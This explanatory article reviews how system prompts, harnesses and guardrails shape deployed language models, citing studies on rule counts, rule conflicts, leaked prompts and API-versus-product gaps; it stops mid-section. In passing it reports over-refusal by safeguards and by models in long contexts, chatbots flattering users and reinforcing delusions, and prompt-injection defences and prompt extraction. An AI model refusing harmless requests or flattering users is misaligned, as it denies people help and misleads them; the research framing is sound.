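# How system prompts and safety guardrails affect the reliability of deployed language models

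## What a deployed model is given, and what real system prompts contain

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Most people use one only through a product, such as a chat application or a tool that edits code. The company behind the product puts its own text before the user's, and often runs other programs that check the model's input and output. These additions can make the model more useful and safer to offer to the public, but they can also make it refuse harmless questions, stop following its instructions or behave differently from the version that someone tested.

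The *system prompt* is the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The *harness* is the software around the model, which assembles its input, runs its tools and passes on its output. A *guardrail* is any measure outside the model's own training meant to prevent harmful output or actions. Some guardrails are sentences in the system prompt. Others are *classifiers*, which are separate and usually smaller models that label a request, reply or action as allowed or not. An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a command line or a web search.

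### The path of one request

*Explore the context window*, an interactive simulation from the AI company Anthropic, uses illustrative numbers to show what its coding agent, Claude Code, gives the model in a typical session. A programmer's request to fix a login error is 45 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Before the programmer types it, Claude Code has already loaded about 7,850 tokens. The system prompt takes up 4,200 of these, and two files of standing instructions from the programmer or the programmer's team take up 320 and 1,800. The rest are notes the model saved in earlier sessions, called its "memory" (680), one-line descriptions of optional instruction files (450), a description of the computer and working folder (280), and the names of connected tools (120). The request therefore makes up about half of one percent of the model's first input.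 A simple chat product would have fewer layers.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works similarly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the agent's harness builds a list of items and gives each one a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. OpenAI's server writes the system message. The harness supplies the tool definitions and the main instructions, followed by a developer message that states which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask before running a command. The harness then adds any instructions from the user's settings and project files, a short description of the working environment, and finally the message the user typed. It sends the environment description under the user role, so text with that role isn't always something the user typed.

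The harness can also add text during the conversation, called an *injected reminder*, which the user often doesn't see. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) explains that an agent called OpenDev uses these reminders because the system prompt's influence fades as the session grows, even though the prompt stays in the model's input. When the harness detects a known kind of mistake, such as ending a task too early, it selects a short stored message, checks a counter that limits how often the message may appear, and adds the message just before the model's next step. OpenDev's developers send these reminders under the user role because, in their early experiments, the model complied with them noticeably more often than with the same kind of text under the system role.

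Chat products use reminders too. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published system prompt for one of Anthropic's chat models, lists six reminders that the company may send "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". One of them, for long conversations, is added to the end of the user's message. Users can also type text there that looks like an official reminder, so Anthropic instructs the model to treat tagged text in the user's turn with caution, especially when it encourages the model to act against its values.

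Many products also run an *input check*, in which a classifier scores the request against categories that the developer has defined. If the classifier flags the request, the product may block it, add a reminder or use a *fallback*, which sends the request to a different, less capable model. Anthropic uses a fallback for its Fable models, sending requests on some sensitive topics to Opus 5. The Opus 5 prompt contains a passage that helps the model explain the switch to a confused user. There, Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards sometimes flag harmless requests and says they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A flag on a harmless request is a *false positive*. The 5% figure includes correct flags as well as mistaken ones, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive. When a model or guardrail declines a harmless request, that is *over-refusal*.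 A fallback avoids the refusal but may give the user a weaker answer.

The model then produces either a reply or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the earlier text and sends all of it to the model again. An agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times before it answers, as Bolin notes, and when the text grows too long the harness replaces it with a condensed version. In Anthropic's simulation, the input has reached about 19,700 tokens by the time the login error is fixed, and most of the growth comes from file contents and test results. If the product has an *output check*, it examines the reply, and the harness passes on what remains.

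| Layer | Who writes it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The product's developer, sometimes with a message from the model's provider | Usually nothing |
| Tool descriptions | The product's developer and the makers of any outside tools | Usually nothing |
| Memory and project files | The model in earlier sessions; the user or the user's team | Nothing in the conversation, though a coding tool keeps them as files |
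| Injected reminders | The product's developer or the model's provider | Usually nothing |
| User's message | The user | All of it |
| Input and output checks | The product's developer or the model's provider | Only their effects, such as a refusal or a change of model |
| Tool use and reply | The model and the tools | The reply in full; tool use often as a single line |

Even a company that publishes its system prompts omits much of what the model is given. Anthropic's *System prompts* page covers the Claude website and mobile apps, and the updates listed there do not apply to the API, which developers use to send requests directly to a model. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who tracks these texts, called Anthropic the only major laboratory to publish the prompts of its chat products. He also pointed out that the published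 text omits the tool descriptions, and got the model to list 23 tools. Five months later, in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked a newer Claude model about rules for ending abusive conversations, which were missing from its published prompt. According to the model's reply, the harness adds separate blocks for memory, search and other features, depending on which are switched on in the session. A model's account of its own input is weak evidence by itself, but the leaked prompts discussed below support it.

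Some products have no single text that serves as the system prompt. *Arbiter* (2026) uses publicly available files to compare three coding agents. Claude Code's prompt has 1,490 lines, Codex's has 298, and that of Google's Gemini CLI has 245. The Gemini prompt exists only as a set of functions, which the harness combines at run time depending on which features are on. The Claude Code text is 78,000 characters, or very roughly 20,000 tokens, compared with 4,200 for the system prompt in Anthropic's simulation. The software package may contain passages that load only in some sessions. Anyone quoting a system prompt's length therefore has to say which parts the figure includes.

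### Reliability and average accuracy

*Reliability* means giving an acceptable result every time, across repeated runs and small changes of wording. Two assistants with the same average accuracy can differ widely in reliability. Suppose each attempts ten tasks, five times per task. Assistant A succeeds on every attempt at eight tasks and fails every attempt at the other two, while Assistant B succeeds on four out of five attempts at each task. Both have an accuracy of 80% (40 successes in 50 attempts), but A succeeds every time on eight tasks and B on none. If B's attempts are independent and each has an 80% chance of success, its chance of getting the same task right five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

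*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by computing (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of successful runs, and averaging over tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. Assistant A scores 1 and assistant B scores 0.36. An assistant that failed every run would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

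Rabanser and colleagues distinguish four properties: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety (how limited the damage from a failure is). They keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide a rare disaster. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over those two years. Most models coped well with simulated tool failures, but rewording an instruction still changed many models' results. The study used only one harness per set of tasks. Its most recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed.

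*Per-rule accuracy* is the share of individual instructions that a model follows, and *all-rules accuracy* is the share of replies in which it follows every instruction. When a prompt has many rules, a model can have high per-rule accuracy but low all-rules accuracy.

### Why a test result may not hold in the product

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adopts the principle from conventional engineering that a claim of reliability requires a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. If a developer changes the prompt, a policy, the model or a tool, the affected parts need testing again. A system's *tested range* is the set of prompts, tools, conversation lengths and safeguards that its evaluation covered. Most published benchmark scores have a narrow tested range because researchers usually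 send the test questions through an API, without the product's system prompt or other layers.

For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven chat systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families and to the closest matching models through the API. They used nine benchmarks and ran each question five times between March and May 2026. For each trial, they opened a fresh browser profile, turned off memory and web search where they could, and submitted the question to both systems within seconds. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and agreement between repeated runs was 2.1 points higher. For ChatGPT, the accuracy gap was about as large as the gap between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 on the API.

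The system prompt is the most obvious possible cause of the gap between product and API results, so Wang and colleagues tested it by adding circulated copies of each product's prompt to their API requests. This changed some results but did not reliably close the gap. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, so the prompt could still be responsible. The researchers also could not confirm that the product and the API were serving exactly the same model. Tracing the gap to one layer would require an *ablation*, which means removing one part of the system and measuring what changes, and outsiders cannot do that to ChatGPT. The study does show that an API score can overstate how well the product performs for users.

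The error can also go in the opposite direction. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had a model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through the ChatGPT product and half through the API. With the older ChatGPT-4o, the API version showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcement of delusions, and the product version referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and reversed, with the product behaving somewhat worse. When Kirgis and colleagues retested one API model two months later, its behaviour had flipped. Their human graders agreed only moderately, though the main results held whichever grader they used. These are older models, and the particular numbers will not carry over to current ones. The reversal between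 models is still a problem for any fixed correction from API scores to product scores, because even the sign of the correction depended on the model here.

### What 407 system prompts contain

Much of what separates a bare model from a product is text. The largest survey of that text, *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026), merges four public collections into a set of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, about 370 of them distinct. Only 31 files are official publications, all from Anthropic. The other 376 are leaks or reconstructions, which may be partial or altered. Of the 407 files, 341 have no near-duplicate in the other collections to check them against. The figures below therefore describe the documents in circulation, which may differ from what the vendors run.

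| Type of product | Files | Mean length in words | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| App builder | 18 | 7,153 | 12,219 |
| Chat assistant | 155 | 5,630 | 7,114 |
| Autonomous agent | 22 | 4,590 | 6,906 |
| Coding agent | 108 | 3,878 | 4,975 |
| Narrow or embedded assistant | 99 | 1,368 | 2,218 |
| Search or research assistant | 5 | 989 | 345 |

In every group except the last and smallest, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. A few very large files raise the averages, so a typical prompt is probably much shorter than the mean for its type.

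The researchers split each prompt into paragraph-sized blocks and used a simple program to assign each block to one category based on its vocabulary. About 58% of the words covered tools and protocol, such as how to call a search function, edit a file or format a command. Formatting and style accounted for 12.4%, memory and context for 7.4%, and safety policy for 5.4%. In coding agents and autonomous agents, tools and protocol accounted for more than 80% of the words.

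These prompts can safely be described as mostly operational, but the exact percentages are unreliable. In an automated check of 48 blocks, with no independent human coder, the program chose the right category for 35, a precision of 73%. It was right on four of the six blocks in each of the tools and safety categories. The ordering is fairly robust, since tools would still lead safety by roughly 39% to 25% even if a third of the words under tools were really about safety. However, six blocks per category are too few to give a reliable error rate. The program also assigns each paragraph to a single category, even when it mixes a tool instruction with a safety rule.

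The most forceful language follows the same pattern. Of 4,725 lines with markers such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", Patsakis and colleagues counted 639 about tool use and 56 about harmful content. They also looked for defences against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions to the model inside a web page or document. In the prompts sampled, 35 of the 62 vendors had at least one such defence, but most of those relied only on telling the model to keep its prompt secret. Most of the prompts in the collection were leaked, which suggests that this instruction achieves little.

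Some system prompts also reuse text from other products' prompts. Half of the five-word sequences in a prompt from Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy also appear in the prompt of another agent, Cline. A developer who reuses instructions this way adopts rules written for a different product, and perhaps for a different model.

For five Claude models, the collection holds both the system prompt that Anthropic published and a leaked one. The published prompts average 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. On average, safety policy makes up 34.5% of the published text and 8.9% of the leaked text, while tools and protocol make up 17.1% and 57.2%. In four of the pairs, between 76% and 94% of the published five-word sequences reappear in the leaked file, which is good evidence that the leaks contain real material. In the fifth, Sonnet 4.6, only 38% do. Most of the extra material is of the kind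 that Willison found missing from Anthropic's published pages. Multiplying the average shares by the average lengths gives roughly 1,100 words of safety text in a published prompt and 1,800 in a leaked one, so the leaked prompts contain more safety text, but it is a smaller share because they contain far more text about tools. Someone who tests a Claude model with only the published prompt is using perhaps 15% of the text that the product's model appears to receive.

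Long prompts also accumulate instructions that can conflict. Patsakis and colleagues found language asking for both conciseness and thoroughness in 286 of the 407 files, or 70%. They also found 116 files with both a ban on lists and a requirement for lists, tables or similar formatting, 85 with instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them, and 15 that combine safety policy with language about unrestricted content. The program behind these counts detects only that both kinds of wording occur somewhere in a file, and many such pairs are compatible. The Opus 5 prompt, for instance, calls for a high-level summary unless the person specifically requests an in-depth one, which a model can follow without difficulty. Nobody has yet established how many of the 286 files contain an actual conflict.

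The text changes often. Across 12 dated releases of Anthropic's published prompts for its Sonnet models, each new version added and removed a combined average of 1,319 words. For the Opus models, the average was 1,424. A replaced word counts twice, as one removed and one added, but these are still large changes to documents of about 3,000 words. A sequence of leaked Claude prompts shows 15,049 words changed per step, more than ten times as many, but much of that is probably because some leaks were more complete than others. The published series is therefore the better guide to how fast a vendor revises its prompts.

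Some revisions respond to quirks of a particular model. Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", then dropped the rule for Opus 4.7. Willison presumes that the newer model no longer had the habit. The rule returned in the prompt for Fable 5.1. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) calls it a "hot fix", a quick patch for something that training had not removed. In the same version, Anthropic replaced a detailed scale for the number of searches, from one for a single fact up to ten for a comparison, with one sentence asking for as many as needed and no more. Breunig suspects that the new model would have followed the numbers too literally. This guess fits the experience of a reviewer who got better presentations from an earlier Fable model after deleting much of an instruction file.

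Other passages go out of date without anyone editing them. The survey counted dates, web addresses, version numbers and model names as perishable references, and found 922 in the 34,900-word prompt for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. That total includes many repeats, since 753 of the references are mentions of just 15 model names. The prompt for Opus 4.6 had to state who the current US president was because the model's training data left this unclear. Anthropic could delete the line once a newer model had learned the fact. The November 2026 prompt for Opus 5 still describes the rerouting of Fable requests as "very recent", although the dates in the same prompt put Fable 5's release five months earlier.

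## Deciding how many instructions and how much text to include

Every rule in a system prompt gives the model one more chance to fail. If a model follows each of *N* rules independently with probability *p*, it follows all of them with probability *p*ᴺ. With 80 rules, a model that follows each one 99% of the time follows all of them in about 45% of its replies. At 95% per rule, it does so in under 2%.

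| Per-rule accuracy | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 45% | 20% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 13% | 1.7% | under 0.1% |

To satisfy 80 rules in nine replies out of ten, the model would need a per-rule accuracy of about 99.87%.

Actual all-rules accuracy can be higher or lower than this baseline. Because rules differ in difficulty, raising the average accuracy to the power *N* gives too high an estimate. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), for example, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided forbidden keywords 99.6% of the time but hit a required reading-ease score only 60% of the time. Failures also cluster, because a model that misreads the task may break many rules in one reply, and this makes the estimate too low. If every failure fell in the same 5% of replies, all-rules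 accuracy would be 95% however long the list. Rules can also interfere with each other, and *p* itself may fall as the list grows.

An older experiment clearly shows the last of these effects. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave ten models writing tasks with one to ten compatible rules and checked the replies with a program. Kutomanov (2026) cites their figures for GPT-4o in *Instruction Capacity*. The model followed a single rule 94% of the time, so the formula predicts that it would follow all ten rules in 54% of replies (0.94¹⁰). It did so in only 21%, because its per-rule accuracy dropped to 85% when it was given ten rules. Using that lower accuracy, the formula predicts 20% (0.85¹⁰). A developer who tests rules one at a time will therefore overestimate how well the full prompt works.

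Harada and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the ten-rule replies. It rated 66% of them fully compliant, three times the true share. These models are now obsolete, but the overcount is a good reason to count violations with a program wherever a rule can be checked that way.

### What happens with dozens of rules

The limit of 150 to 200 instructions that many developers have heard about is a poor guide to what current models can follow. It comes from *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025), which asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. The best model included 68% of the words at 500. Some models were almost flawless up to a threshold and then declined quickly, while others declined steadily from the start. The software company Arize repeated the test in 2026 and reported the improvement in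 an article titled *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*. The original test also used only one kind of rule, which was to include a given word.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) used a more varied set of rules. Five models wrote short essays under 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules. Five of the rules stayed the same: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Eliav wrote the rules in four formats, put them in either the system prompt or the user's message, and ran each combination 20 times, giving 160 replies per model for each number of rules. The table below shows the share of replies that followed every rule, with the independence formula's prediction from the same model's ten-rule result in brackets.

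| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% (88%) | 24% (77%) | 0% (60%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% (84%) | 31% (71%) | 1.9% (51%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% (72%) | 12% (52%) | 0% (27%) |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% (53%) | 10% (28%) | 0% (8%) |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% (35%) | 9% (12%) | 0.6% (1.4%) |

All-rules accuracy was effectively zero for all five models at 80 rules and exactly zero at 120. The stronger models fell furthest below their predicted accuracy. If Sonnet 5 had kept the per-rule accuracy implied by its ten-rule result, it would have followed all 80 rules in 60% of its essays, but it never did so in 160 attempts. The real gap is probably larger than the table suggests, because half of the rules in the ten-rule prompt were harder structural rules, while most of those added later concerned single words.

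This design cannot separate two possible explanations for the result. The models may lose track of rules as the list grows. The essay may also become harder to write, since every required word has to fit into the same short text without breaking the word limit or using a banned word. Even a skilled human writer would struggle with 155 such words. All-rules accuracy is also a strict measure, because an essay that misses one word out of 80 scores the same as one that ignores the whole list. A score of zero means that no essay followed every rule, but the model may still be useful in a product where some rules matter far more than others.

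### Interference between rules

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, directly measured how rules interfere with each other. They gave three models requests for advice along with random sets of up to 20 rules, drawn from a pool of 22 covering format, length, wording, structure, reasoning and content. Per-rule accuracy was about 96% with one rule. With 20 rules, it fell to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini.

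Part of this loss was unavoidable. Of the 231 possible pairs of rules, 15 are contradictory, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. The rule requiring valid JSON, a strict data format, conflicts with nine others, including those requiring headings and bullet points. In one reply to eight rules, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON, which broke four other rules with no sign of an error. A model that chose well which rules to drop could do much better, since dropping four (JSON, all-lowercase text, the code block and one of the length limits) removes all 15 contradictions.

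For the other 216 pairs, Anand and Chattaraj predicted how often the model would follow both rules by multiplying its success rates on each rule alone. Sonnet 4.6 did significantly worse than predicted on 26 pairs. For example, it always followed the rules to write exactly five bullet points and to include a section on assumptions when given either one alone, but it never followed both together. Results were better than predicted on 42 pairs, often because a required section gave the model a natural place for something else, such as its sources.

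Anand and Chattaraj attribute the collapse mainly to these pairwise conflicts, but their counts do not fully support this. GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicting pairs of the three models but lost the most accuracy. Something else must have contributed, whether conflicts among three or more rules or a general decline as the number of instructions grows.

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, reached a similar conclusion about conflict with up to ten rules. They had a model answer under every pair of rules and counted how often it broke at least one. Their average conflict score rose from 0.24 with two rules to 2.03 with ten, which they take as a partial explanation for the decline. However, the score adds up all the pairs and divides by the number of rules, so it grows with the length of the list even if the pairs are no harder. Corrected for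 this, the score is about 0.23 per pair at every length. The score also rises when a rule is hard by itself. A developer who is about to add a rule can reasonably use the score as a warning, but it doesn't isolate interference between rules.

### Rule count and text length measured separately

Kutomanov designed a test in which the instructions don't interfere with each other. The model receives a stream of random nouns and a list of replacement rules, such as "lake -> stone", and must copy out the text with every replacement made. Each rule applies to a different word, and a program can determine the correct word at every position. Kutomanov sent 2,958 of these requests to GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024. Each request contained 1 to 256 rules and 20 to 10,240 words of text, and together they yielded 642,430 replacements to score.

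The analysis uses log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because the effects of different factors can then be added. A loss of one unit divides the odds of success by about 2.7. The last column below shows how each loss would change the success rate of a replacement that otherwise succeeds 95% of the time.

| Change | Loss in log-odds | 95% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many rules | 0.43 | 92% |
| A rule placed 65th to 128th in the list instead of first | 1.05 | 87% |
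| Twice as much text, beyond roughly 270 words, near the start of the answer | 1.60 | 79% |
| Twice as far into a long answer | 2.67 | 57% |
| Every word needs replacing, instead of very few | 9.35 | 0.2% |

Doubling the number of rules affected accuracy less than doubling any other factor. How densely the replacements were packed into the text mattered far more. With eight rules and a text of only eight different words, the model got about half of the replacements right. With eight rules and 64 different words, it got nearly all of them right, even though the text was longer. Text length limited accuracy at the start of the answer, but deep into a long answer only position mattered, so the effects of length and position did not simply add up.

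In about a third of the requests, the model also skipped lines of the text or stopped early. The odds of this grew with density and with roughly the 3.5th power of the text's length. At a given length and density, the number of rules made no difference. All nine requests with 256 rules failed this way, but their texts were also long.

Kutomanov summarises the results as an "instruction capacity" of 37 to 38 rules at 95% accuracy, or 18 to 19 when every word needs replacing. The calculation adds together the list-position penalties of all the rules up to the last, but any single replacement is affected only by its own rule's penalty, so the capacity isn't the number of rules at which accuracy falls to 95%. Under the published coefficients, a replacement governed by the last of 37 rules loses about 2.8 units from a starting level of 18.8 and is still almost certain to succeed in a short text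 with few replacements. The capacity may be useful for comparing models once someone has measured others in the same way, but it isn't a limit on prompt length. Its closeness to the 40 rules at which Eliav's models were failing is a coincidence.

The experiment shows that rule count, text length and density have separate effects, at least in one old model, but not why. Kutomanov suggests that referring back to the rules becomes harder for the model as its answer grows, and that neighbouring replacements compete for a limited ability to apply rules, but notes that both ideas still need their own tests.

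In a control test on newer models, Anand and Chattaraj padded their 20-rule prompts with extra text without adding any rules. Sonnet 4.6's per-rule accuracy fell from 63% to 49%, while that of the two weaker models barely changed. Extra text alone can evidently reduce accuracy, but the effect depends on the model.

### Order, placement and format

The studies report different results on whether a rule's position in the list matters, most likely because they tested lists of very different lengths. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that models broke later rules more often than earlier ones. Elder and colleagues, who used at most ten rules, found no consistent effect in five open models. According to Kutomanov's account of the 2025 results from Jaroslawicz and colleagues, models in that study also followed early and late rules about equally well in short lists, and the gap was widest at 150 to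 200 rules before it closed again at the highest counts. In Kutomanov's own data, placing a rule in one of the first eight positions barely reduced compliance, and later positions reduced it progressively more.

The direction of the effect also varies between models. In a 2024 experiment that Kutomanov describes, Li and colleagues asked models to write a text containing a list of required words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 included the early words more often, while LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b included the late ones more often. The order of the whole list can matter too. When Anand and Chattaraj sorted their 20 rules by category and changed nothing else, Sonnet 4.6's score dropped from 63% to 50%. Developers with ten rules or fewer probably have little to gain from adjusting the order. With a longer list, the only safe approach is to shuffle the rules and see whether the results change.

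The effect of placement is just as unpredictable. Eliav moved the same block of 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message. Per-rule accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B, fell by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and did not measurably change for Sonnet 5. OpenDev's developers send their reminders under the user role because their model complied better that way, but that result may not hold for other models.

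Format usually made little difference. Eliav compared markdown (text with symbols for headings and bullets), plain text, prose and tables. No model did reliably better with markdown than with plain text. Most differences were around two points or less, though Qwen 35B did better with plain text at five of the six lengths, by 4.8 points at 160 rules. Gemini Flash was the exception, doing much worse with prose and tables than with plain text from 40 rules upwards. At 80 rules, the gaps were 10.7 points for prose and 15 for tables. Many of the failed replies contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's internal check of the rules. A developer who tested a format on one model and then switched to another would probably miss a failure like this.

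Rewriting the rules can help more than reformatting them. Anand and Chattaraj had Sonnet 4.6 group and merge each set of rules and state which rule takes priority in a conflict. Across sets of 8 to 20 rules, this raised per-rule accuracy by 11 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but had no clear effect on Sonnet itself. Neither padding nor sorting produced the same gain for GPT-5-mini, so the rewriting seems to be responsible. However, the baseline was a raw list, and the gain might be smaller over a prompt written by a competent person.

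### How much text a model can use

Documents, tool results and earlier messages can make the input many times longer than the system prompt. In a second experiment, Eliav generated a fictional encyclopaedia of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures, and gave the same five models between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of it. Each question asked for a fact stated in the text, included a false claim for the model to correct, or asked about something the text never mentioned. Because a program had invented everything in the encyclopaedia, no model could answer from its training.

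Up to 64,000 tokens, every model recalled at least 98% of the facts in every format. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku was near its maximum input and recalled 87% of the facts from prose or tables but only 38% from plain text. At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 did better with plain text, recalling 87% of the facts compared with 67% from prose or markdown. Format matters for long documents near a model's limit, but no format was best for every model. The same facts took 22% to 37% more tokens in the other formats than in plain text.

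The models invented no answers in 5,760 questions about missing facts, and they agreed with a false statement in at most 8.3% of cases under any condition. However, the share of false-statement questions they declined to answer rose with the amount of text. Claude Haiku went from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 70% at 64,000 and 90% at 128,000. Sonnet 5 went from 15% to 79% at 512,000, and Gemini Flash reached 35% at 256,000. The scoring counts any non-answer about a missing fact as correct, so the lack of invented answers partly reflects this reluctance to answer.

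Claude Haiku's refusals at 64,000 tokens are odd because it could still find nearly every fact when asked directly. Whatever the cause, a user would experience these refusals as over-refusal, although no safety rule was involved. A team that sees more refusals in long sessions should check input length before rewriting its safety instructions.

Most system prompts are far shorter than the inputs that caused these failures, so their length alone is unlikely to produce them. Looking up a fact is also easier than obeying a rule throughout a conversation. Kutomanov's literature review describes a 2024 experiment, MMMT-IF, in which three models had to obey up to six accumulating requirements over 20 turns. The share of requirements they followed fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the last. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised that share by an average of 22 percentage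 points. The models therefore failed partly because they had trouble finding the requirements among earlier messages. This supports injecting reminders of a few important rules, though the models tested are old.

Compliance can also lapse early. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tracked whether coding agents obeyed an instruction in a project file each time they wrote a function. About 66% of the runs given the instruction had at least one omission, and in half of those runs the first came by the fourth function. After the first omission, the agents still complied 55% of the time. The number of functions written predicted compliance better than the time elapsed or the number of turns. This fits Kutomanov's finding that accuracy depends on how far the model has got in its output.

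### How far test rules resemble real ones

In all of these rule-count experiments, every rule applied to every reply. In real system prompts, however, a rule about refunds is irrelevant to most conversations, and much of the text in the prompts that Patsakis and colleagues collected explains tools the model may not need in a given session. The *N* in the formula should therefore be the number of rules that apply to a particular reply.

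Suppose that a prompt has 80 rules, that the model follows each one 99% of the time when it applies, and that a typical request triggers eight of them. The chance of following all eight is 0.99⁸, or 92%, compared with 45% if all 80 applied. But the model may also wrongly act on the 72 rules that do not apply. If it does so for each of them once in a thousand replies, the chance of a fully correct reply falls to about 86%. That error rate is only an illustration, because none of the experiments above added irrelevant rules to measure how much an unused rule reduces reliability.

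Real rules are harder in other ways. A program can check whether a word appears, but often cannot check whether a reply is tactful or a source is reliable. Kutomanov describes AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark built from the instructions of real agent applications. Each instruction contained an average of 11.9 constraints, and the best model tested fully satisfied fewer than 30% of the instructions. The models struggled most with complicated conditions and tool descriptions. A dozen real constraints can evidently be harder to follow than several dozen demands for particular words. Counts from artificial lists are therefore useful for comparing two versions of a prompt, but they do not give a safe maximum number of instructions.

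### Keeping a rule, loading it when needed or enforcing it in code

Suppose a shop's customer-service assistant has 40 rules. Ten of them, such as those on tone and accuracy, apply to every reply. Another six apply to every reply but are mechanical, such as requiring the output to be valid JSON and under 150 words. The other 24 cover returns, warranty claims and delivery changes, with eight rules for each. Assume that the model follows each applicable rule 98% of the time and that the independence formula holds.

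An ordinary reply has 16 applicable rules, so the model follows all of them 72% of the time. A reply about a return has 24, which lowers the rate to 62%.

The six mechanical rules should move into code. The harness can wrap the reply in JSON, count the words and ask for a shorter version when necessary. If this works every time, all-rules accuracy rises to 82% for ordinary replies and 70% for returns. Handling JSON in code also removes the interference that a JSON rule can cause. However, the benefit of using code depends on how accurately it can check a rule. Elder and colleagues had a model rewrite its replies to ten-rule prompts and kept the best of five versions. Per-rule accuracy rose from 66% to 70% when the same model chose the best version, and to 75% when a program that could check the rules exactly chose it. A rule such as "be tactful" has no exact check and should stay in the prompt.

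Rules that would be expensive to break also belong in code. If the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above €200, the refund tool can reject any such request that lacks it. Even 99.9% compliance with a rule in the prompt would let through one unapproved refund in every thousand attempts.

The 24 specialised rules could be loaded on demand. Claude Code does this with optional instruction files, keeping only a one-line description of each in the prompt until the model needs the full text. Loading does not reduce the number of rules that apply to a return, which is still 18 after the move to code. It helps only if the shorter prompt makes the model follow each rule more reliably, or stops it from applying warranty rules to a delivery question. However, the harness or the model may fail to load the right file. If this happens in 5% of returns and always spoils the reply, all-rules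 accuracy falls from 70% to 66%. Per-rule accuracy would have to rise from 98% to about 98.3% to compensate. That increase is small, so loading could easily be worthwhile for rules that most conversations never use. For rules needed in half of all conversations, loading saves less text and a failure to load does more damage.

No experiment has compared these three options on the same set of rules. Eliav recommends splitting a prompt across turns, tools or a separate check once it passes about 40 simultaneous rules, but leaves testing that advice to future work. The shop can run its own test by replaying the same returns conversations, first with the eight rules always present and then with the rules loaded on demand, and counting how often the model breaks a rule or fails to load one it needs.

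## Finding and settling conflicts between instructions

A model can break a rule because something else in its input conflicts with it. Two rules may contradict each other outright, as when one requires JSON and the other requires plain prose. A general rule may suit most requests but be wrong for a particular one. The developer who builds the product, the operator who runs it for customers, and the user may also give conflicting rules.

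Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes cases where Claude Code received both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments" in a single request. The conflicting instructions came from the system prompt, optional instruction files and users' own messages. The two instructions are compatible when the code needs no comments, but not when a complicated function needs explaining. The system prompt had told the model to write no comments by default, and never more than one short line. Anthropic accepted that this rule would be wrong for some requests because older models often wrote incorrect comments.

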